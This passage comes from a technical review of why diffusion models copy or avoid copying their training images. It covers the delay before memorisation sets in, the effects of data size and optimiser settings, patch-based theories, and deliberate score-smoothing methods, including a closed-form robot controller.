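error after time t = (initial error) × exp(−λt),

where λ measures how strongly that component affects the training loss. Components shared by the whole distribution, such as the general layout of a face, have a λ that doesn't depend on n.

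To copy the training data, a network must learn other components. At low noise, the empirical score differs from the true score mainly in a small region around each training point, where the empirical score points toward that training point. A noisy training sample falls in any given region with probability 1/n, so the components there have a λ proportional to 1/n. Suppose λ is 1 for a shared component and 1/n for a local one. At t = 10, the shared component's error has almost vanished, while the local component's error is still 37% of its initial size if n = 10 and 99% if n = 1,000.

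The smoothness of the network adds to the delay. An update at one input also changes the output at nearby inputs, by almost the same amount. But the inward pull has opposite signs on opposite sides of a training point, so an update that improves the fit on one side makes it worse on the other. The two effects nearly cancel when the region is small. Favero and colleagues therefore obtain a time of at least order

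n/σ^ν,

where ν is 1 for a common type of network in this simplified setting and 2 for the random-layer network of Bonnaire and colleagues. In experiments with one hidden layer, the time followed this formula for both n and σ. It also did so when they initialised the network in a way that lets its internal features change during training, which the simplified theory doesn't cover.

Bonnaire and colleagues reached the same proportionality by calculating every λ for the random-layer network when n, d and the number of hidden units are all large. The values fall into separate groups, one for learning the true score and one for memorising. In their simulations, the error in the score at the end of the first phase fell with more data, roughly as √(d/n). More data therefore gives a better model and more time before copying starts.

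Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with more data, in proportion to n, even when all the models have seen each of their images equally often after the same number of steps. They ensured this by using the whole training set in every step. With a fixed batch size, a network sees each image less often when the training set is larger, and this alone might have explained the delay.

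### Model size, batch size and learning rate

Marion and Wu varied four settings on CIFAR-10: the number of images (2,048 to 16,384), the number of parameters (3 million to 201 million), the batch size (16 to 128) and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. They took memorisation to begin when training and test loss separated.

| Change | Steps until the losses separate | Best match to real images before then |
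|---|---|---|
| More training images | Rise in proportion to n | Better |
| More parameters | Fall | Better |
| Larger batches | Fall in proportion to batch size | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Don't fall in proportion to the rate | Better |

Adding parameters made networks memorise sooner but also improved their images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the ratio of parameters to data matters, since adding data and removing parameters would then have similar effects. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the width of their network halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to start copying. The smallest usable training set therefore stayed about the same, at least between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

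Marion and Wu's result on batch size conflicts with the other studies. They found that the onset depends on the total number of images processed, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Favero and colleagues found that the number of steps hardly changed between small batches and the full training set. If Marion and Wu's rule held up to full batches, the number of steps would be proportional to n/n and so wouldn't depend on n, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues observed.

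The choice of optimiser might explain the difference. Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Larger batches make the gradients less noisy, so Adam can move faster in directions that stay consistent from step to step. Favero and colleagues compared batch sizes using plain gradient descent, which makes no such adjustment. They also found that the proportionality to n holds under Adam, but this doesn't show how batch size affects Adam. Running both optimisers on one network, with batches from 16 up to the full training set, would show whether the optimiser explains the difference.

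A high learning rate could also prevent copying for a different reason. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum in some direction. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If the curvature λ is above 2/η, each step moves further from the minimum, so training can't settle there. Marion and Wu argued in an earlier paper with Gérard Biau and Claire Boyer that the empirical score is usually a minimum this sharp.

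That argument concerns the end of training, but in the CIFAR-10 tests a high learning rate helped earlier and made little difference once memorisation had begun. The highest rate tested was close to the point where training breaks down, which left little room to test whether a higher one would prevent copying altogether.

The tests also produced a result that none of the theories predicted. The distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again, whether Marion and Wu compared the outputs with training or test images. For a while, the model had a low training loss but a poor output distribution. They split the loss by noise level to look for the cause but didn't find it. They didn't see the effect on ImageNet.

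### What early stopping can't supply

If training stops before a model starts copying, the model has learned only what it could from its data by then. Favero and colleagues measured this with an artificial grammar, which let them check every generated string against the rules. Each string has 8 symbols, and rules at three levels determine which symbols can form pairs, which pairs can form groups of four, and which groups of four can form a string. The grammar allows 262,144 strings, and earlier work predicted that a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules.

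With 256 training strings, the model produced valid strings only once it had started copying. With 16,384, its error rate fell below 15% well before any copying, so it was producing valid strings that were not in its training data. A harder grammar with five levels needed about 10,000 examples, but Favero and colleagues trained the model on only 1,024. It learned the lower levels but never the top two, so its strings were valid as a whole only when they were copies.

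For faces or photographs, the equivalent would be pictures with convincing textures but parts that don't fit together. In such a case, early stopping prevents copying but the outputs have poor fidelity, and longer training improves them only by making them less novel.

### What networks learn most easily

Neural networks generally learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that this keeps the learned score close to the true one for a long time, because only the rapidly varying part of the empirical score depends much on the particular training points.

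Smoothing the score is different from widening the bumps of a kernel estimate. Suppose there are two training points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0). At low noise, the exact weighted average jumps from one point to the other. If a network replaces this jump with a straight line, its estimate at any location (x, y) between them is (x, 0). The reverse equation then leaves x unchanged and shrinks y to zero, so the sampler ends on the line between the training points, with no noise left. A wide kernel would also produce new points, but with noise in both directions.

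This works well if the true data fill the gap between the training points. But the average of two unrelated photographs looks like a double exposure, so a general preference for smooth functions can't fully explain how networks generate realistic images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues proposed a preference more specific to images in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). A classical way to remove noise is to write an image as a sum of patterns and shrink the weak ones, which are mostly noise. The researchers found that trained networks do something similar, using wave-like patterns that follow the contours of each image. The networks used such patterns even on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better, so the preference seems to come from the network as well as the data.

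*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. But transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part, did not appear to have this preference. Since transformers also generate new images, the wave-like patterns can't be the only explanation.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli derived a more exact prediction from the structure of convolutional networks. In a small convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it, and the network treats patches the same way wherever they are. The best possible model with these limits resembles the patch model in the previous section, but it compares each patch with patches at every position in every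 training image, not only at its own position. One part of a new picture can therefore come from the corner of one photograph and the next part from the middle of another.

This model has no adjustable weights, so it makes a definite prediction for any starting noise. Hunt and colleagues report that its predictions matched the individual outputs of small, fully trained convolutional networks with a median r² of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A patch's position still has some influence because a network can detect the edges of the image.

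Hunt and colleagues then compared a local patch model with larger U-Nets and transformers, which can use the whole image. Agreement again reached about 0.9 on four image datasets, but only after 10 to 30 passes through the data, and it slowly declined with further training. Locality is therefore a fixed limit for the small convolutional networks, while the larger networks behave as if they were local for a while and then begin to use information from farther away.

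### Where copying gives way to new images

The patch model starts to copy when a noisy patch carries more than log n units of information about the clean image. Hunt and colleagues derive this from the weights that the model gives to the training images. They measure the spread of these weights by their entropy, which is log n if all the images have equal weight and zero if one image has all of it. If a noisy patch carries I units of information, they prove that for large n and large patches

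entropy = log n − I, or zero if I exceeds log n.

The effective number of training images that contribute to each pixel is therefore n divided by e^I. With 50,000 images, this is about 340 at I = 5 and about 17 at I = 8. Above I = 10.8, a single image determines the pixel.

Hunt and colleagues checked the formula using patches 5 pixels wide. The calculated entropies followed it closely for artificial data. For CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, they could calculate only an upper bound on I, and the results were consistent with that bound. But the boundary is for the patch model, so it applies to a trained network only while the network behaves like that model.

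Trained networks undergoing this change produce the recurring images that Pham found, which match no training image. To detect them, Pham trained models on 38 training set sizes for each dataset, from two images to the full set, and generated four times as many images as each model had trained on. A generated image counted as a copy if it was very close to a training image, as recurring if it was very close only to another generated image, and as new otherwise.

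For church photographs, the share of recurring images peaked when the training set had 4,896 images. One recurring image, from a model trained on clothing, showed a shirt with one sleeve. The training set had many shirts with two sleeves or none. Pham suggests that models may build such images by recombining parts of training images, as in Kamb and Ganguli's account.

Pham also added noise to generated images and measured how much the model could remove while still returning to the same image. Copies tolerated the most noise, recurring images less, and new images almost none. In a simple example with training points on a circle, a model trained on 2 points returned those points. With 9, it also returned a few points that weren't in the data, and with 1,000 its samples spread around the whole circle.

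Two training points at −1 and 1 illustrate how a recurring sample could arise. Their noisy density has a single peak at 0 when σ is at least 1. At the exact optimum, this peak disappears once σ falls below 1, but a network that can't follow the change in the score might keep pulling samples toward 0.

The measured share of recurring images depends on thresholds that Pham chose by inspection and on the number of generated images. Doubling that number revealed more recurring images near the peak, though the overall pattern stayed the same. Pham did not vary training time, so it isn't clear whether stopping earlier would move the peak or remove it.

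### Which explanations can hold together

Limited capacity and limited training time are compatible explanations for why trained networks often don't copy. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the smallest training set for which the model produced no copies at three training times, and found that its size grew as training continued. They expect this size to approach a fixed limit set by the network's capacity. A network trained on fewer examples than that limit avoids copying only if training stops in time, while one trained on more can't copy however long it trains.

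One of their runs may have been close to the limit. With 32,768 portraits, the rule of 300 steps per image predicts copying after about 9.8 million steps, but the training and test losses were still close together after 11 million. That network had 4 million parameters for about 34 million pixel values, so a lack of capacity may have added to the delay. Repeating the run with a much larger network would help separate the two effects.

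The learning rate argument and the theory of the delay can both be true of a real network, although they seem to conflict. In the first, the minimum is too sharp for training to settle there, while in the second, the loss is so flat in the directions that lead to copying that training moves slowly. The curvature of the loss changes as the weights change, so the loss may be flat along the way and sharp at the end. But the two theories predict different outcomes for very long training. If training time is the only obstacle, copying eventually begins at any learning rate, whereas a sharp minimum would keep a model trained at a high rate from ever copying exactly.

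Long training would also test the role of architecture. A network that processes only small patches should keep recombining them indefinitely, while one that processes the whole image should eventually copy its training images. Hunt and colleagues' comparisons give some support to this, but no single experiment has trained both kinds of network on the same small dataset until the whole-image network copies. The wave-like patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues described don't seem necessary for the delay before copying, since Favero and colleagues also observed it in a transformer trained on text.

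Marion and Wu think the main reason large models don't copy is that the time to copying grows with n and soon exceeds any realistic training budget. At 300 steps per image, a billion images would require 300 billion steps. The number would differ for other networks and optimisers, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller to change this conclusion.

That figure applies when every image appears once. An image that appears 100 times has a weight of 100/n in the training loss, so by the same reasoning a network should learn it about 100 times sooner. This fits the earlier finding that Stable Diffusion mostly copied heavily duplicated images. Even when the average delay is long, models can copy some images that appear only once, since they copy isolated images more often than others.

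## Deliberate smoothing of neural models, from 2023

When a trained network avoids copying, nobody chooses in advance how far its score should differ from the empirical score. Since 2023, researchers have also changed the empirical score deliberately, with a setting that works much like a bandwidth. They start from its exact formula, s(x, σ) = (m(x, σ) − x)/σ², where m is the weighted average of the training points.

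### A penalty on the size of the score

Baptista and colleagues added a penalty on the squared length of the score to the training loss, a technique called Tikhonov regularisation. At each location and noise level, the best value v then minimises

|v − s|² + γ|v|²,

which gives v = s/(1 + γ). The penalty shortens the score but doesn't change its direction. (The average of |s|² for an exact score is the roughness integral that Good and Gaskins penalised in 1971.)

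The weight γ has to grow as the noise falls. Suppose a single training point xᵢ already dominates the weighted average. With a constant γ, the reverse equation gives x − xᵢ = Cσ^(1/(1+γ)), which still goes to zero, so the sampler still copies. With γ = c/σ², the score becomes

v = (m − x)/(σ² + c),

which stays bounded at any fixed location, and the solution is x − xᵢ = C√(σ² + c). A distance of C√c therefore remains when σ reaches zero, about as much as if an ordinary sampler had stopped at σ = √c.

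In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the path that was at 0.3 when σ = 0.5 ended at 1. With the penalty, it ends at about 0.986 for c = 0.0001, 0.86 for c = 0.01 and 0.62 for c = 0.1.

Baptista and colleagues tested these three values on 20 points in the plane. The samples collapsed onto the data at c = 0.0001 but not at the two larger values. Most samples were more than 0.01 from every training point from c = 0.01 upward. But at c = 0.01 the distance to the nearest training point is typically about 0.1, so a training point with some noise added would also pass this test. In an image, that noise would be visible as grain.

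The penalty also worked when used to train small networks. Their samples stayed farther from the data as c rose from 0.001 to 0.1. c is part of the training objective, unlike a stopping time.

### A floor under the density

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so it is very sensitive to errors where the estimated density is close to zero. Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, limited this by never dividing by less than a small number b:

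v(x) = ∇f̂(x) / max(f̂(x), b).

Here f̂ is a kernel estimate with normal bumps of width h. Where f̂ is above b, this is the ordinary score of f̂. Elsewhere that score is multiplied by f̂/b, which shortens it. The approach comes from empirical Bayes, the branch of statistics that uses many noisy measurements to correct each one, as in the stopwatch problem.

They set b = 1/n², which is 0.04 for the five waiting times. With h = 1, the floor changes the score at 5.37 minutes only from −1.09 to −0.93. At 20 minutes, where the estimate has almost no density, it changes the score from −12 to nearly zero.

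Wibisono and colleagues proved that this estimate is consistent if the true density has tails no heavier than a normal curve's and a score that changes at a bounded rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, random sampling contributes an average squared error of order 1/(nh^(d+2)), and blurring contributes one of order h². The two balance when h is of order n^(−1/(d+4)), the same bandwidth as for estimating a density. The error is then of order n^(−2/(d+4)), and no method has a better worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

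Scores are harder to estimate than densities. In one dimension, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data for a score and 18 times as much for a density. In ten dimensions, it takes about ten million times as much for a score and 3,200 times as much for a density.

Wibisono and colleagues proposed using the floor at every noise level of a diffusion sampler, and their guarantee covers samplers that stop at a positive noise level. If the sampler continued to zero noise, a fixed floor b would not prevent copying, because the density at x grows like 1/σᵈ along a path with x − xᵢ = Cσ. The density eventually exceeds b, and the full score then pulls the path into the training point xᵢ.

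Baptista and colleagues tested a version in which the floor keeps its effect. They compared b with the sum of the terms exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)), which doesn't grow as σ falls. Near an isolated training point, the full score then applies only within a distance of σ√(2 log(1/b)). In the plane, normally distributed noise exceeds that distance with probability b, so roughly 1% of samples should escape collapse at b = 0.01, 10% at b = 0.1 and all at b = 1. In their experiment on 20 points, collapse weakened as b rose through these values.

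The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. Every step needs the density at the current position, which requires computing the distance to every training point. On CIFAR-10, a sampler with 1,000 steps makes 50 million image comparisons for each new image.

### Averaging the score over nearby positions

Neither the penalty nor the floor changes the score's direction, so at low noise it still points at a single training point. In *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023) changed the direction as well. They replaced the weighted average at x with its mean over M slightly shifted positions:

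v(x, σ) = (1/σ²) [(1/M) Σ m(x + τεⱼ, σ) − x].

The εⱼ are random shifts, and τ sets their size. At low noise, m is the nearest training point. If x is close to the boundary between two training points and one of four shifts crosses it, the target is three quarters of the nearer point plus a quarter of the other.

Scarvelis and colleagues proved that, as the sampler takes smaller steps, its outputs converge to averages of M training points, with repeats allowed. For the waiting times and M = 2, the only possible outputs are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 and 8. Seven of these are not in the training data, but the distribution still consists of spikes, and no output can exceed 8. A larger M allows more values between 0 and 8.

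Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out exactly how much copying remains in the example with training points at −1 and 1. Chen replaced the weighted average's jump at x = 0 with a straight line running from x = −(1 − κσ) to x = 1 − κσ, where a smaller κ means more smoothing. A path that is at x when the noise level is σ then ends at

x/(1 − κσ)

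if it is on that stretch, and at the nearer training point otherwise.

With κ = 1, a path that is at 0.3 when σ = 0.5 ends at 0.6 instead of 1. If sampling starts at that noise level from the noised training data, about 16% of outputs are new and the rest are exactly −1 or 1. Halving κ raises the share of new outputs to about 31%. Sampling with a smoothed score can therefore produce new points between two training points and still reproduce the training points most of the time.

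Chen also found that small networks learned almost this function when trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of a network's weights. Stronger weight decay gave a smoother score. For these networks, the penalty is essentially equivalent to penalising ∫ |g″(x)| dx, where g is the learned score, so it favours functions that bend little.

Scarvelis and colleagues tested different amounts of smoothing, set by a parameter τ, on 500 points from a checkerboard pattern. A small τ brought the samples closer to the true distribution. At τ = 1, the samples spread over the whole region enclosed by the data, including the squares that should be empty. They found which τ worked best by comparing the samples with 5,000 fresh points from the true distribution, much as one can select a bandwidth using held-out data.

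On butterfly pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, the method needed no training and took 0.41 seconds per image on a laptop. A standard diffusion model trained for more than five hours took 1.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor and scored worse on a common measure of image quality. The smoothed images had softer details because they were averages of real ones. Averaging worked because the butterflies were lined up in the same position, and Scarvelis and colleagues don't expect it to suit most photographs.

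For faces, they averaged short codes instead of pixels, using a network that turns images into codes and back. The results were better than those of a comparable variational autoencoder but worse than those of the best diffusion models. They discarded the codes that still matched training codes exactly.

The method also has to search the training data at every step, but it doesn't need to use every point. In a checkerboard test, using the 15 nearest training points and 15 random others gave almost the same distribution as using all 500.

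### Sharing the weight among more training points

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, changed the weights inside the average. They first trained a network without telling it the noise level. Each training point then acts mainly at the noise level that matches its distance r from x, and its weight is roughly proportional to r^(−(d−2)). They also divided the exponent by a temperature T, which gives

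wᵢ ∝ rᵢ^(−(d−2)/T)

for training points at similar distances. In a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. At T = 1, a training image that is 1% farther away than another gets about 2 × 10¹³ times less weight. At T = 100, it gets only 26% less.

Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature as the noise fell and trained the network on the resulting averages of each image's nearest neighbours. In one test, they used 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, wild cats with long ears. An ordinary diffusion model copied its training images, while the higher-temperature model produced images such as a grey animal with a caracal's face and short ears.

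Setting the temperature too high ruined the images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model had a Fréchet Inception distance of 6.56 from the test images (lower is better). With T = 7/σ and 100 neighbours chosen by pixel distance, this rose to 51.08. When the neighbours were chosen with a network trained to recognise objects, it was 7.98. Averaging therefore does less damage when the neighbours look alike in ways that matter to people. A model trained on all of CIFAR-10 rarely copies its training images anyway, so these scores mainly show how much smoothing harms image quality, rather than how much it reduces copying.

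### One last step onto a surface

Lyu and colleagues left the empirical score unchanged and altered only the end of sampling. Their sampler stops at noise level σ = h, which gives a training point plus noise, and then takes a single step to the weighted average:

x_new = x + h² s(x, h) = m(x, h).

Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k. The noise moves a training point along the surface and away from it. Movement away from the surface adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance from every nearby training point, so it cancels in the weights. Movement along the surface determines which training points enter the average. The last step therefore removes most of the movement away from the surface but keeps the movement along it.

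They proved that when h is of order n^(−1/(k+4)), the output distribution is within about n^(−2/(k+4)) of the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This rate doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The empirical distribution's error is about n^(−1/k), so the new method's error falls faster with more data when k is at least 5. At k = 26, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as much data with the new method, and about 67 million times as much with the empirical distribution.

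Simulations with a six-dimensional surface agreed with both rates, and the errors hardly changed when the surrounding space grew from 16 to 512 dimensions. The required bandwidth h is still a problem for photographs. At k = 26, halving h requires about a billion times as much data, and with a large h the last step averages images that may have little in common.

### Robot control without a network

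Averages of recorded movements are often usable movements, which makes robot control a better fit for this kind of smoothing than photography. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, built a controller directly from demonstrations. Each one pairs a situation zᵢ with a short sequence of actions aᵢ. To choose actions a in a new situation z, the controller runs a diffusion sampler with weights proportional to

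exp(−|a − aᵢ|²/(2σ²) − |z − zᵢ|²/(2h²)).

It also averages over random shifts of size τ in the actions, as Scarvelis and colleagues did. The bandwidth h sets how similar a past situation must be to count, and τ sets how freely the controller blends actions. Blending can be dangerous if τ is too large. For example, if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path hits it.

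A real robot arm using this controller pushed a T-shaped block to its target in 18 of 25 trials (72%), although all the demonstrations came from a simulation. Preparing the controller took half a second, while training a neural version took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The table gives success rates in simulation, except for block pushing, where the score is the share of the target area covered.

| Task | Smoothed score, no network | Nearest recorded action | Trained diffusion model (transformer) |
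|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Square | 80% | 14% | 89% |
| Transport | 59% | 1% | 84% |
| Can | 29% | 2% | 100% |
| Tool hanging | 20% | 7% | 87% |

The smoothed controller did far better than one that reused the nearest recorded action, but on two of these tasks it did much worse than the trained model. Mishra and Manchester think the main difficulty is measuring how similar two situations are. On the can task, the can's starting position also varied more.

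### Choosing the amount of smoothing

All these methods have at least one setting that someone must choose, and theory supplies a formula for only two of them.

| Method | Setting | How to choose it | Effect of too much smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the score | c | By trial | Samples keep much of their starting noise |
| Floor under the density | b | 1/n² in theory, by trial in the 20-point test | Samples stall before they reach the data |
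| Averaged score | τ and M | Comparison with fresh data | Samples fill gaps that should be empty |
| Higher temperature | T and the number of neighbours | By trial, checking image quality | Images stop looking realistic |
| Last step onto a surface | h | Order n^(−1/(k+4)), with a tuned constant | Averages fall off the surface |
| Robot controller | h and τ | By trial on the task | Actions ignore the situation or blend badly |

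In January 2025, Baptista and colleagues wrote that methods proposed to reduce memorisation had "not gained traction" in practice. Later work has continued to develop them, and *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), for example, builds on the sampler of Scarvelis and colleagues. But the examples here are still research projects, and the robot is the closest to practical use. Uptake may have been slow partly because ordinary networks already smooth the score to some extent without having to search the training data.

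Mishra and Manchester added new demonstrations to a trained robot controller without retraining its network, by combining the network's score with a closed-form one.
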